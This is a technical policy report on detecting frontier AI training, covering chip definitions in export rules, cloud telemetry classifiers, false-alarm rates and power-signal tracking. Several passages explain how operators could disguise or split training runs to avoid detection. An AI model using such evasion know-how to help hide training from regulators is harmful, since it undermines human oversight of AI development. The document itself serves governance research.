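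*Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues, 2025) reports the speed of the slicing method on two Nvidia chips. On a GB200, which contains the same generation of GPU as the B200, the method multiplied 64-bit matrices up to 2.3 times as fast as the chip's own 64-bit hardware. On the RTX Pro 6000, which has much less 64-bit hardware, it was up to 13.2 times as fast. When the method was used in QR factorisation, a standard step in solving large sets of equations, the whole factorisation ran up to 3.7 times as fast on the RTX Pro 6000, and the errors were no larger than with ordinary 64-bit arithmetic.

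Schwarz and colleagues tested the method's accuracy on matrices that contain both very large and very small numbers. With a fixed number of slices, the method produced large errors. Their program therefore examines the numbers first, chooses how many slices to use, and switches to the chip's 64-bit hardware if it would need too many. This check kept the errors as small as in normal 64-bit arithmetic and took less than 10% of the running time. The B300 has very little 64-bit hardware, so it would slow down sharply whenever the program switched.

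Nvidia wants to make the method easy to adopt. Bayraktar (2025) presented a plan to build it into cuBLAS, the company's standard library for matrix arithmetic. A user would turn it on with a setting, and other software that relies on the library would then use it too.

Świrydowicz and colleagues at AMD found emulation (imitating 64-bit arithmetic with other hardware) useful in far fewer cases. On a B200, Ozaki-II with 8-bit integers beat ordinary 64-bit arithmetic only for matrices with at least about 4,096 rows. It needed about 120 gigabytes of memory to multiply two matrices with 40,960 rows, compared with 37.5 for the ordinary method. The team also multiplied the columns of one matrix by powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same amounts, which should leave the product unchanged. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic gave the same answer each time, but the emulated answers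 changed, and with extreme scaling they were badly wrong. The team tested emulation without an automatic switch like Nvidia's.

The Ozaki scheme applies only to multiplying large, dense matrices, so it does not cover a climate model's grid updates. Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that such multiplication makes up less than 10% of scientific computing. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) argues for a much wider use of emulation, but its best figures, such as 473 teraFLOP/s on Rubin, are calculated upper limits, and Nvidia's own figure is about 200. Nvidia and AMD both have a commercial interest here, because Nvidia is selling emulation on AI chips and AMD is about to sell a chip with fast native 64-bit arithmetic. However, the AMD measurements fit what is known about climate models, and Nvidia's tests do not contradict them, because those tests covered only matrix problems.

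The 10% could grow if scientists rewrite their programs. Lockwood mentions an Nvidia method for simulating fluids that replaces the Fourier transforms such programs normally use. Emulation would probably also make simulations harder for a monitor to recognize. A job that spends its time on 64-bit arithmetic is probably a simulation, but under emulation the same job keeps the tensor cores busy with 8-bit matrices, as AI training does.

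### How export controls define an advanced chip

The United States already has a legal definition of an advanced chip that does not depend on what the chip is for. The main measure is total processing performance, which multiplies the chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The remote-access rule uses the same measure to set its limit. Regulators calculate the figure for each number format and use the highest. The October 2023 version of the export rules set the main limit at 4,800.

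| Chip | Speed × bits | Total processing performance |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 |
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 |
| MI430X, counting only 64-bit arithmetic | 200 × 64 | 12,800 |
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 |
| B200 | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 |
| B300 | 14,000 × 4 | 56,000 |

The definition covers the main chips for training large models, and anyone can use a chip's data sheet to check whether it qualifies. But the definition also covers chips for other purposes. The MI430X would exceed the limit nearly three times over even without its AI hardware. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, exceeds it slightly.

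Multiplying by the number of bits counts one 64-bit operation as equal to eight 8-bit ones, so the measure favors neither scientific computing nor AI. But it can mislead about training. The B300 scores 3.5 times as high as the H100 because of its 4-bit speed, but it is only about 2.3 times as fast with 16-bit numbers.

The rules don't cover chips just below the limit, and manufacturers design chips to fall there. The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it also had a fast connection to other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with slower connections. The 2023 rules dropped that condition and added a test of speed per square millimetre, which stops a company from avoiding the limit by selling the same design in smaller pieces. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed but faster memory, making it good at inference. About seven H20s match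 one H100 for training, so a run at the EU threshold would need roughly 21,000 H20s for 90 days instead of 3,200 H100s. That would cost more and use more power, but a large company could do it.

### The case for targeting AI chips

According to Wiblin and Harris's summary, Heim hopes to enforce safety rules by controlling access to the most advanced chips specialised for AI. In 2023 he thought that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months of training. He suggested a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips. If only AI developers needed AI chips, game players, banks and climate scientists would not have to register. Sastry and colleagues similarly recommend excluding small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from any controls.

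A monitor can already ignore the CPUs in phones, office computers and web servers, which are too slow to train a leading model. It is harder to decide which of the remaining data-centre chips count as AI chips. Sastry and colleagues define them as high-end data-centre chips "targeted at AI use cases", which depends on the customers the seller has in mind. An inspector can measure a chip's speed and memory, but those measurements would not show that the GPUs in the Alps supercomputer were installed partly for weather forecasting.

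A developer could also train on a chip outside the definition. A monitor could rule out training at a laboratory only if the laboratory's chips were slow at AI. Removing 64-bit hardware from AI chips would not help, because scientific chips would remain just as good at AI. AMD could have made the MI430X without fast low-precision hardware, but weather centres now train neural networks themselves, so few of them would want such a chip. If a law exempted scientific chips, AI developers would have a reason to buy them.

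The definition would also need constant updating. Within a few years, Nvidia's emphasis has moved from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones, and a rule based on 8-bit integer speed would now miss the B300. A single developer, Anthropic, uses Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 plausibly made up over half of Anthropic's computing capacity, measured by power, in late 2025. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing the list of controlled technology periodically, and warn that controls give people a reason to smuggle chips or design around the rules.

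In the interview, Wiblin was more worried about better training algorithms. If they keep improving, a home computer may be able to do what once took an AI supercomputer, and a registry would have to include ordinary graphics cards to be useful. Wiblin and Harris suggest this could be only a decade or two away. Heim replied that the largest developers would still be ahead and that monitoring would at least give people more time. His reply is reasonable for a registry meant to find the most capable models, but it doesn't address models that reach a fixed level of danger, which people can train on cheaper and cheaper hardware.

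### A perfect label would not separate training from inference

Suppose every AI chip carried a label that nobody could remove, and scientists never used these chips for other work. A monitor who counted the chips in a building would know they were used for AI, but not whether the company was training a model or using one to answer customers' questions.

In the rule for training compute, 2 of the 6 FLOP per parameter per token are for the forward pass and 4 are for the backward pass. To see why, suppose a single parameter is 0.5 and its input is 4.

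1. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies the two, which gives 2, and adds this to a running total. That is one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP.
2. The backward pass starts from the end of the network and works out how much the model's error would change if that total changed. Say the answer is 0.1.
3. To find how the error depends on the parameter, the chip calculates 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and adds it to a total for the batch. That is another 2 FLOP.
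4. To find how the error depends on the incoming number, which came from the previous layer, it calculates 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and adds it to a total for that layer. That is the last 2 FLOP.

Inference stops after the first step. Each of the three calculations is a multiplication followed by an addition, and across a whole layer each becomes a matrix multiplication. The same tensor cores do all three in the same number formats, so a chip that is good at training also has the arithmetic hardware that inference needs.

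A third of the calculation in ordinary training is therefore the forward pass, which is also the calculation done in inference. The share is higher when developers save memory by deleting some of the forward pass's intermediate results and recalculating them for the backward pass, as many do. If they repeat the entire forward pass, the chip does 8 FLOP per parameter per token, and half of them are forward.

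Training has requirements that inference doesn't, such as memory for those intermediate results and regular summing of gradients across the cluster. Researchers have measured how well such differences show up in chip readings. But these are differences between jobs, so a label on the chip cannot show them. Lockwood calls the B300 "clearly a part optimized for inferencing", while Nvidia advertises projected performance of up to 2.6 times the previous level in training large language models. For Rubin, Nvidia lists separate 4-bit speeds for inference and training.

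Chips that can only do inference would help a little. If a developer served all its customers from them, a monitor could concentrate on the developer's GPUs. Few developers would accept this voluntarily, because it would stop them from moving chips to research when customer demand is low.

### Reinforcement learning mixes the two

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because generating text is part of the training. The model has to write several answers to each problem before the developer can score them and adjust the parameters.

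Writing the answers takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, comparing them with a fixed copy of the model takes 2, and adjusting the model takes 6. The first two steps are inference by any physical description, and they make up 40% of the calculation. Without the fixed copy, the share of inference falls to 25%. If the developer keeps the copy but discards half of the answers before the other two steps, because the model would learn nothing from them, the share rises to 50%.

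Inference probably takes up a larger share of chip-hours than of computation, because a chip writing an answer one token at a time often has to wait for data from its memory. If writing runs at 10% utilisation and everything else at 40%, writing the answers takes half of all chip-hours, and the comparison with the fixed copy takes another eighth. A monitor that checked the chips at a random moment during the training run would then find them doing inference more than 60% of the time.

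The developer can do the two kinds of work on different chips, even in different buildings. One cluster can write answers while another adjusts the parameters. The first cluster sends back text, which is small, and needs a new copy of the parameters from time to time. For a model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters, each copy is 140 gigabytes, which an ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send in about two minutes. An inspector at the first site would see a language model answering questions, with no backward pass or gradients.

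Some inference becomes part of training only afterwards. A company can save the answers its chatbot gives to customers, pick out the ones people liked, and train its next model on them months later. The company need not have decided whether to train on those answers when its chips generated them.

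## Recognising training from provider records and chip readings

A cloud provider can learn much more about a job than the type of chip reveals. Its records show how many chips a customer reserved, how the network connects them and how long the customer kept them. While the job runs, the provider can also measure power, memory use and other physical quantities without opening the customer's files. Researchers have used such readings to tell training from other work with about 98% accuracy, though only on small machines. Even at that accuracy, most alarms would be false in a data centre where few jobs are training. It is also unclear how often a climate simulation would be mistaken for training.

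### What a provider can see without reading the data

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that cloud providers should help enforce AI rules, as banks help enforce rules against money laundering. A provider would verify the identities of its largest customers, estimate how much computation each one does and work out what kind of job it is running. To find out whether this was practical, they studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six companies between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that many providers already collect most of the necessary data for billing and maintenance.

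| What the provider can record | What it suggests about the job | Do providers collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and their network | Tens of thousands on a fast network suggest large-scale training | Yes, to set up the service |
| Hours of use | An upper limit on the size of the job | Yes, for billing |
| Power draw | How hard the chips are working | Some do |
| Traffic between servers | How the job divides its work among chips | Some do |
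| Activity of arithmetic units and memory | Fairly constant in training, usually variable in inference | Some do |
| Operations at each numerical precision | Low precision suggests AI and not most kinds of science | Rarely for a single customer |
| Changes to a model's parameters in memory | Direct evidence of training | Not possible in 2024 |
| Code, data and settings | What the job is | No |

Supercomputing centres also collect large amounts of such data, using monitoring services that are always on (Cankur, 2026, *Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications*).

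How much a cloud provider can see depends on the type of rental. Usually the provider runs a layer of its own software beneath the customer's and can take readings from the chips there. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer controls all the software on the server, so the provider struggles to get readings from inside it. The provider still controls the network and knows how many chips the customer has.

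The simplest way to classify a job is to look at what the customer ordered. A customer who asks for tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network is much more likely than others to be planning a large training run, so the provider can ignore nearly everyone else. But the climate team that used 8,192 chips on Alps would also look suspicious, at least to a provider watching for runs near the EU threshold.

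A legal threshold in FLOP does not solve this problem, because the number of chips and the hours of use show only the maximum computing a customer could have done. Once the provider has identified a job as training, an estimator like the one in *FLOP Around and Find Out*, which also accounts for data passing between two chips, could help work out the size of the run.

For the identification, Heim and colleagues suggest a procedure along these lines:

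1. The provider lists the few hardware configurations it offers that could train a leading model efficiently.
2. It records readings from known jobs on each configuration.
3. It uses them to set simple limits, or to train a classifier, which is a program that learns to sort new examples from labelled old ones.
4. It verifies the identity of every customer who wants such a configuration, and asks what they will run.
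5. It runs the classifier on the job, compares the result with the customer's answer, and investigates where the classifier is unsure.

A large training run would probably keep its chips' arithmetic units steadily busy, send data between chips in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. A long climate simulation shares some of these traits, so a classifier would have to rely on finer differences to tell the two apart.

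### Early tests on neural networks

Most of the early evidence that this could work came from a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released recordings of 3,430 jobs whose content was known, and invited others to identify the jobs from the recordings alone. The cluster had 224 servers with two V100 GPUs each. For each GPU, the recordings give seven readings: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is free and in use, the temperatures of the chip and the memory, and the power draw.

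Each job trained one of ten kinds of neural network, which came in 26 variants. The classifier had to identify the variant from about one minute of readings. The best results came from a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the power varied by more than a certain amount. The forest used only 28 numbers calculated from the readings, seven for how much each reading varied and 21 for how each pair of readings varied together.

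Tang and colleagues got 93.0% of the answers right using a minute from the middle of the job, but only 81.8% using a minute from the beginning. They suggest that the first minute may go to loading and preparing data, which looks much the same for any network.

Weiss, McDonald and colleagues improved on this in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022) by using the whole recording. They cut each recording into 100 or 1,000 pieces and, for each piece, calculated either the average of each reading or how much it varied. Either way, the best classifier was right at least 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the best of the short samples.

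That figure may be too high for jobs that the classifier wasn't trained on. Many jobs ran on several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 recordings. Weiss and colleagues split the recordings into training and test sets, apparently without keeping each job's recordings together. The classifier could therefore have been trained on a recording from one GPU and tested on a recording from another GPU running the same job.

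More importantly for a monitor, every labelled job was AI training. The classifier was never tested on inference or simulations, so its 95% accuracy doesn't show how often it would mistake other work for training. Tang and colleagues planned to add scientific programs later. Only about a tenth of the jobs trained language models, while a single family of image networks accounted for over 40%.

Heim and colleagues found these results encouraging but doubted they would hold in a commercial data centre. Researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few types of machine and with more uniform software and data than real customers use. Heim and colleagues also wrote that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

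### A test of training against other work

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran the test that the MIT data did not allow. They recorded training, inference and non-AI work on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Once a second, they took nine readings: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, the power draw, the temperature, the clock speeds of the chip and its memory, and the data moving in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the server.

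Any recent Nvidia GPU supplies these readings without noticeably slowing the job. More detailed readings can slow it greatly. According to Rahman and Tajdari, one proposal uses a tool that analyses each small program on the chip but adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a ten-day training run would take at least 130 days.

The collection contains 1,404 runs:

| Kind of job | Runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 |
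| Training disguised as something else | 421 |
| Inference | 352 |
| Scientific computing | 65 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 36 |
| Rendering and video processing | 36 |
| Idle GPU | 34 |
| Other | 14 |

The classifier turns the readings into a label in four steps:

1. It takes 30 seconds of readings at a time, and starts a new window every 15 seconds.
2. From the 270 readings in a window, it calculates 166 numbers. Many are averages, extremes and measures of variation. Others describe changes over time, such as whether the power rises and falls at regular intervals, whether memory use is growing and how much of the time the chip is idle.
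3. A random forest of 400 trees uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the GPU is training a model.
4. If the probability is above a chosen level, the classifier labels the window as training.

The changes over time matter because a single measure of the work often cannot separate training from inference. On an H100, Rahman and Tajdari measured the arithmetic intensity of 286 configurations that did not train a model, nearly all of them inference. Of these, 101 fell within the range for training. This happens, for instance, when a language model reads a long question, because it processes all the words at once and multiplies large matrices, as in the forward pass of training.

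Rahman and Tajdari therefore recommend deciding in two stages. The first determines whether the job is machine learning, using everything in the readings, including the levels of power and memory use. The second determines whether a machine-learning job is training. It uses only patterns in the readings, not absolute levels, so that it isn't fitted to the power one particular model draws on one particular chip.

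Total energy use alone can't show whether a customer is training a model or running inference, contrary to the claim that energy will always reveal training. Because of the backward pass, training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same number. But a provider doesn't know how many tokens a customer has processed, and inference on three times as many tokens would use about the same energy as training.

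#### The results

The classifier labelled 98.2% of the windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the windows from training jobs (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other windows as training. Rahman and Tajdari present these as results for undisguised jobs, but they calculated them from 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so they seem to have included the disguised runs.

For undisguised jobs, the reported accuracy on new runs was 100% when the classifier had learned from all nine GPU models. Accuracy fell to an average of 97.6% when the classifier was tested on a kind of job left out of its learning data. The second figure is more relevant to a provider whose customers run unfamiliar programs. Disguising jobs lowered accuracy further, to 43–87% for the most difficult disguises when the classifier had not seen them before.

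The classifier can be less accurate on unfamiliar hardware. When it had learned from a single consumer graphics card, it was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre GPUs. Accuracy was above 90% when it learned from one data-centre model and was tested on another, and over 99% when it learned from eight GPU models and was tested on the ninth. A regulator could therefore largely avoid the problem by collecting readings from many kinds of GPU.

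But all nine models come from Nvidia. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips provide their own readings, and a classifier would need to be tested separately on these chips. This is a large gap, since Google and Anthropic rely heavily on them.

#### How far the results apply to large jobs

The 1,404 runs took about 65 hours in total, less than three minutes each on average, and none used more than the eight GPUs of a single server. By contrast, the Apertus team used thousands of chips for months. Rahman and Tajdari expect large training runs to remain easy to recognise because their chips must communicate so much. Their results support this a little, since training on several GPUs was harder to disguise than training on one. But this evidence concerns missed training runs, and does not show how often a large simulation, whose chips also communicate constantly, would cause a false alarm.

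The range of AI jobs was also limited. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test inference for many users at once, which a company with a popular chatbot runs all day. Their list of ordinary training jobs also doesn't mention reinforcement learning, where the label "inference" could be correct for a 30-second window even though the job as a whole is training.

A provider would have to keep updating any such classifier because, as Heim and colleagues point out, the readings depend on the model's design and the training method, and both change. A more efficient algorithm could make next year's training look different from this year's, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

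### Whether a climate simulation would set off the alarm

Rahman and Tajdari don't list any climate or weather models among their test jobs. Their examples of scientific computing are Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and n-body simulations, which track many objects as they attract one another. They give no separate error rate for the 65 scientific runs, so readers can't tell from the published figures how often the classifier mistook them for training.

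The overall rate sets only a loose limit. Scientific jobs made up 65 of the 537 runs that were not training, or about 12%. If every false alarm came from one of them, and all runs produced the same number of windows, the classifier got about a quarter of the scientific windows wrong:

3.06% ÷ 12.1% ≈ 25%

If every false alarm came from inference instead, it made no mistakes on science at all. The published 3.06% is compatible with both.

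A climate model would probably be fairly easy to recognise. Its memory-bound grid updates should draw less GPU power than training does, and two of the nine readings measure memory activity and power directly. The classifier was also trained on Fourier transforms, which have a similar bottleneck because they do little arithmetic for each byte they move.

The timing is less helpful, because a monitor that takes one reading a second cannot follow cycles shorter than two seconds and would miss ICON's basic step. It might detect the slower exchange between atmosphere and ocean, but on Alps that exchange happened about as often as an Apertus training step. The classifier uses many other features and may still tell the two apart, but these timing problems make a test on small Fourier transforms a poor substitute for a test on a full climate model. The Swiss centre has run ICON and Apertus on identical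 chips, so it would be well placed to make the comparison.

If a weather centre trains a neural network, the regulator also has to find out what kind of network it is. The MIT results suggest that chip readings could help with this, because the readings were enough to tell ten kinds of network apart, although none of the ten was a weather-forecasting model.

### Why most alarms could be false

A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms if nearly all the jobs are innocent. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs and 10 of them are training. Suppose also that the rates in Rahman and Tajdari apply to whole jobs:

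correct flags: 10 × 0.989 ≈ 10

false flags: 990 × 0.0306 ≈ 30

share of flags that are right: 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 25%

The classifier finds practically all the training, but only one flag in four is right. In the published test, 97.4% of the flags were right, because training made up more than half of the material. The same classifier does much worse when training is rare:

| Training jobs among 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
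|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 31 | 3% |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 100 | 99 | 28 | 78% |
| 500 | 495 | 15 | 97% |

If 10 of 1,000 jobs are training, the classifier could make only about one false alarm among the other 990 for nine in ten of its flags to be right. That false-alarm rate, 0.11%, is nearly 30 times lower than the one Rahman and Tajdari measured.

The classifier is much better at identifying jobs that are not training. In the same example, it leaves about 960 jobs unflagged, and each has roughly a 1 in 9,000 chance of being training. An inspector could set those aside and examine the 40 flagged jobs.

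Both calculations treat a job as a single decision, but the measured rates are for 30-second windows. A 90-day job contains about 259,000 such windows, so if each had an independent 3.06% chance of a false alarm, a harmless job would set off nearly 8,000 false alarms. The provider could easily deal with this by flagging a job only if most of its windows in a day looked like training, because scattered errors would almost never add up to a majority.

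Waiting would not help if the errors came from a few jobs that always look like training. The provider would still suspect the same 30 innocent customers after three months of watching. The published figures suggest that this may be the case. If the errors were brief and random, accuracy should have risen as the classifier saw more of each job, but it stayed between about 98% and 99% as the windows grew from five seconds to two minutes. This evidence is weak because most of the runs lasted only a few minutes. An error rate for each type of job would show whether the errors come from the same few jobs.

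The provider can also improve the odds by looking only at large jobs. Perhaps half of the customers who use thousands of AI chips for weeks are training a model, so the last row of the table would apply. But the tests covered no jobs of that size, so the true rates could be quite different. This group would still include some innocent jobs, such as the largest climate simulations, and mistaking one of those for training would harm the scientists and embarrass the regulator.

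The classifier's alarm threshold is adjustable. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for secret training would set it low and accept more false alarms, while a provider would set it higher to avoid bothering honest customers. If a provider runs the check for a regulator, the two would have to agree on the threshold beforehand.

### What a second check would add

Suppose the provider runs a second check on the 40 flagged jobs, which recognises 95% of training jobs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the two checks' errors are independent, about 9.4 training jobs and 1.5 others stay flagged on average. About 86% of the flags are then correct, but the two checks together miss an average of more than half a training job.

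The benefit depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If a simulation looks like training in the first set of readings, another classifier that uses the same readings will probably be wrong about it too. If the second check wrongly flags half of the 30 innocent jobs, 15 of them remain flagged and only 38% of the flags are right.

A count of operations at each numerical precision would be a useful second check because the nine readings include nothing similar. Heim and colleagues suggest it could distinguish AI from most scientific computing. It would work less well for simulations that use 32-bit numbers or emulate 64-bit arithmetic. Providers would also have to explain the collection of these counts in their terms of service, since they do not normally gather such detailed data on individual customers.

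The provider could also check the storage traffic for the heavy output of a climate simulation. It can measure this traffic without reading the files. Measurements at the building's power supply would be another source of evidence.

After that, a person can ask the customer to explain the job. If a weather centre declared a climate simulation before the job began, the provider only has to check whether the readings fit. A centre that publishes its research can usually point to the results. Asking 40 customers is manageable, but asking 1,000 would be a nuisance for everyone. The consequences of false alarms matter as much as their number. Thirty are tolerable if each leads to a phone call, but not if each leads the provider to shut down a job or report a customer to the government.

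Heim and colleagues suggest that customers who do not want to explain a job could prove certain facts about it with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps code and data secret from the provider. The environment can issue a signed statement about what ran there, and the customer chooses how much the statement reveals. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this for AI rules in commercial use.

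### Limits set by privacy

Looking inside a job is the obvious way to identify it, but providers promise not to do this without permission, except to keep their systems working or when the law compels them. Heim and colleagues call direct access to customers' code and data unacceptable. Confidential computing, which uses trusted execution environments, can also make such access technically impossible. Classifying jobs from physical readings partly avoids the problem, because the readings contain no text, code or parameters.

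The readings still pose a privacy risk. Rahman and Tajdari describe theirs as privacy-preserving, but Weiss and colleagues' classifier used seven readings rather like these to identify which kind of neural network a job was training. A developer might regard the kind of network, and the date it started a large run, as trade secrets. A provider could reduce the risk by sending the regulator only the label and deleting the readings after a set time.

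United States law may give the readings less protection than the data. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. Under the third-party doctrine, that protection is weaker for information someone has voluntarily given to a business. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, argues that the weaker protection may apply to records of computing use but not to encrypted content.

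The article also warns that a court might treat a provider as a government agent if the provider has no purpose of its own for monitoring customer data. Providers can say that they measure power and chip activity for maintenance, but they would have more trouble claiming a purpose of their own for a classifier they built only because a regulator wanted one.

A provider that trains its own models, as Google does, has no customer to protect and little reason to report itself. A regulator could ask it for the same nine readings, but Rahman and Tajdari stress that their results hold only if the readings are genuine. When a company controls both the machines and the software, the two researchers would want hardware that protects the readings from tampering, signs them before they leave the chip and confirms that nobody has replaced the monitoring program.

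## Recognising training from electricity use and other outside signs

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) warn in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that software a company controls could report chip readings it never measured. An inspector can avoid relying on that software by clamping their own power meter around a supply cable. The meter works whatever the chips are running and can be added to an existing data centre. However, it provides less detail, because a meter at the building's supply measures only the total power used by all the chips, fans and pumps at each moment.

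### What satellites, permits and grid records show

Inspectors can use satellite pictures to find a country's largest data centres without entering the country. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what to look for in pictures where each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less. The main halls are very large, usually with flat, pale roofs. Around them are an electrical substation, rows of backup generators and cooling towers with big circular fans. A warehouse can be as large, but it has lorries and loading bays around its edges instead. Pictures taken over months also show how fast a company is building.

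The report compares pictures of two sites, one at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with the companies' announcements and finds inconsistencies. It concludes that nobody should rely only on company statements, official construction timelines or permits. Epoch AI combines all of these sources with satellite pictures to track large American sites.

Satellite pictures allow only a broad estimate of how much power a site can use, because the power plant may be somewhere else and, in hot countries, the substation may be indoors. Heim and his colleague Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power draw are all hard to determine from space. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellite pictures cannot show the chips, and it limits its method to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may be inside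 ordinary buildings. A training run at the EU's threshold needs only about 3.5 to 5 megawatts, so a developer could do it in a building that no analyst would pick out.

Electricity records give a better figure for power. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and thinks power monitoring can already be used for coarse detection. Facilities already meter their electricity, and infrared sensors can find an undeclared data centre from its heat. Ansari adds that inspectors could roughly estimate the amount of computation from the energy used.

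That conversion is only approximate, because the energy a chip uses per operation varies with the number format, the data and the voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this variation on A100 chips and calculated how much undeclared work a reading of total energy could fail to rule out. Their deliberately cautious upper limit was 116% of what the machine could have computed in the declared number format. It fell to about 6% under the strictest conditions they considered, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work.

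Grid operators also record how much power large customers draw, and have had reason to study data centres closely. On 22 July 2026, a single fault on a power line caused data centres in the eastern United States to move about 3,800 megawatts of load to backup supplies. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reviews such events and explains that equipment at the grid connection cannot always show why a data centre's demand changed. A drop in computing and a switch to backup power can look the same there.

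### Why a training cluster's power rises and falls together

Second-to-second changes in electricity use are more helpful for recognising training than the total used. In a year of measurements, the Virginia utility Dominion found demand rising and falling about once every 2.5 seconds. Engineers at first mistook this for a stability problem in the grid. Cheerla gives it as an example of the swings that a data centre's workload can cause when thousands of chips train in step.

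According to *EasyRider*, an ordinary cloud data centre runs tens or hundreds of millions of small jobs, and its software staggers their starting times, so its total power use changes slowly over minutes or hours. In training, by contrast, all the chips calculate and then exchange gradients at nearly the same moment. In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) cite measurements in which calculation takes up 55–80% of each cycle. Power then drops by around 30% while the chips communicate.

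Suppose 10,000 chips each vary their power by 200 watts. If they all rise and fall together, the building's demand swings by 2 megawatts. If each chip follows its own timing, most of the swings cancel out and the total varies by only about 20 kilowatts, because it grows with the square root of the number of chips. A meter on the building's supply can therefore distinguish one large synchronised job from many small unrelated ones. But climate simulations also run on thousands of chips that wait for one another, so synchronisation is not unique to training.

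The signal may also get weaker for reasons unrelated to inspections. Grid companies dislike these swings, and Southern Company, an American utility, now limits those that repeat between 0.1 and 5 times a second to 10 megawatts. A cluster big enough for Grok 4's training run draws roughly 175 to 250 megawatts, so a 30% drop would be well above the limit. Its owner would have to smooth the demand, for instance with batteries. An inspector who knows about the batteries can put the meter between them and the chips.

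### Following the cycle

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, which Kimpson, Baker and Graham published in October 2026, presents a test for training based on the power cycle. The main difficulty is that the cycle's speed varies, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. An overheated chip or a congested network link slows the whole job, sometimes for hours. In the eight-server recording in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, the power use of single servers also dipped independently, probably while they waited for slower ones.

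The three researchers instead used a method that follows a moving signal, which engineers developed for sonar and physicists later used to search for gravitational waves. It works like this:

1. The meter records the total power for five minutes, and the program cuts the recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. For each piece, the program measures how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
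3. It looks for a path from the first piece to the last that stays on strong frequencies. It deducts points whenever the path jumps to a different frequency, so a path that drifts slowly scores better than one that leaps about.
4. If the average score is higher than 99% of the scores from declared inference, the program reports training.

Inference scores low because customers' requests start and finish at irregular times. Its power use varies a lot, but no single frequency stays strong for long.

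#### Simulated power and the main result

The researchers simulated all the power recordings because they had no measurements from a large facility. For training, they used Ko and Zhu's model with 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second and added the slow drift. One large job accounted for 90% of the load, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs made up the rest. For the comparison, they replaced the large job with inference and kept the small ones. They generated 200 five-minute recordings of each kind.

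The tracker found every large training run when the drift was small or moderate, and 96% of them at the largest drift tested. It wrongly flagged at most two of the 200 inference recordings (1%). A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift.

The accuracy of this false-alarm rate depends on how realistic the simulated inference is. Ko and Zhu do not model inference, so the researchers built their own simulation from published descriptions of how inference systems schedule their work. They have not checked it against measured power. Real inference could be more regular than the simulation. The researchers note that a company processing a large batch of stored questions repeats the same calculations, which might produce a cycle like that of training.

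With a false-alarm rate of 1% per recording, a building that ran only inference would set off about three false alarms a day, so an inspector would want to combine a whole day's recordings. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, the combined recordings revealed at least 87% of the simulated training runs that operators tried to hide. In a small-scale experiment, hiding a run increased the computing needed for the same result by 93–267%.

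#### How fast the meter has to be

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. With one reading a second, the tracker found only 33% of training runs. An inspector could easily buy a suitable meter, but much existing grid data is not detailed enough because utilities routinely collect about one reading a second. Cheerla notes that more specialised grid recorders report 30 or 60 times a second, which would be fast enough.

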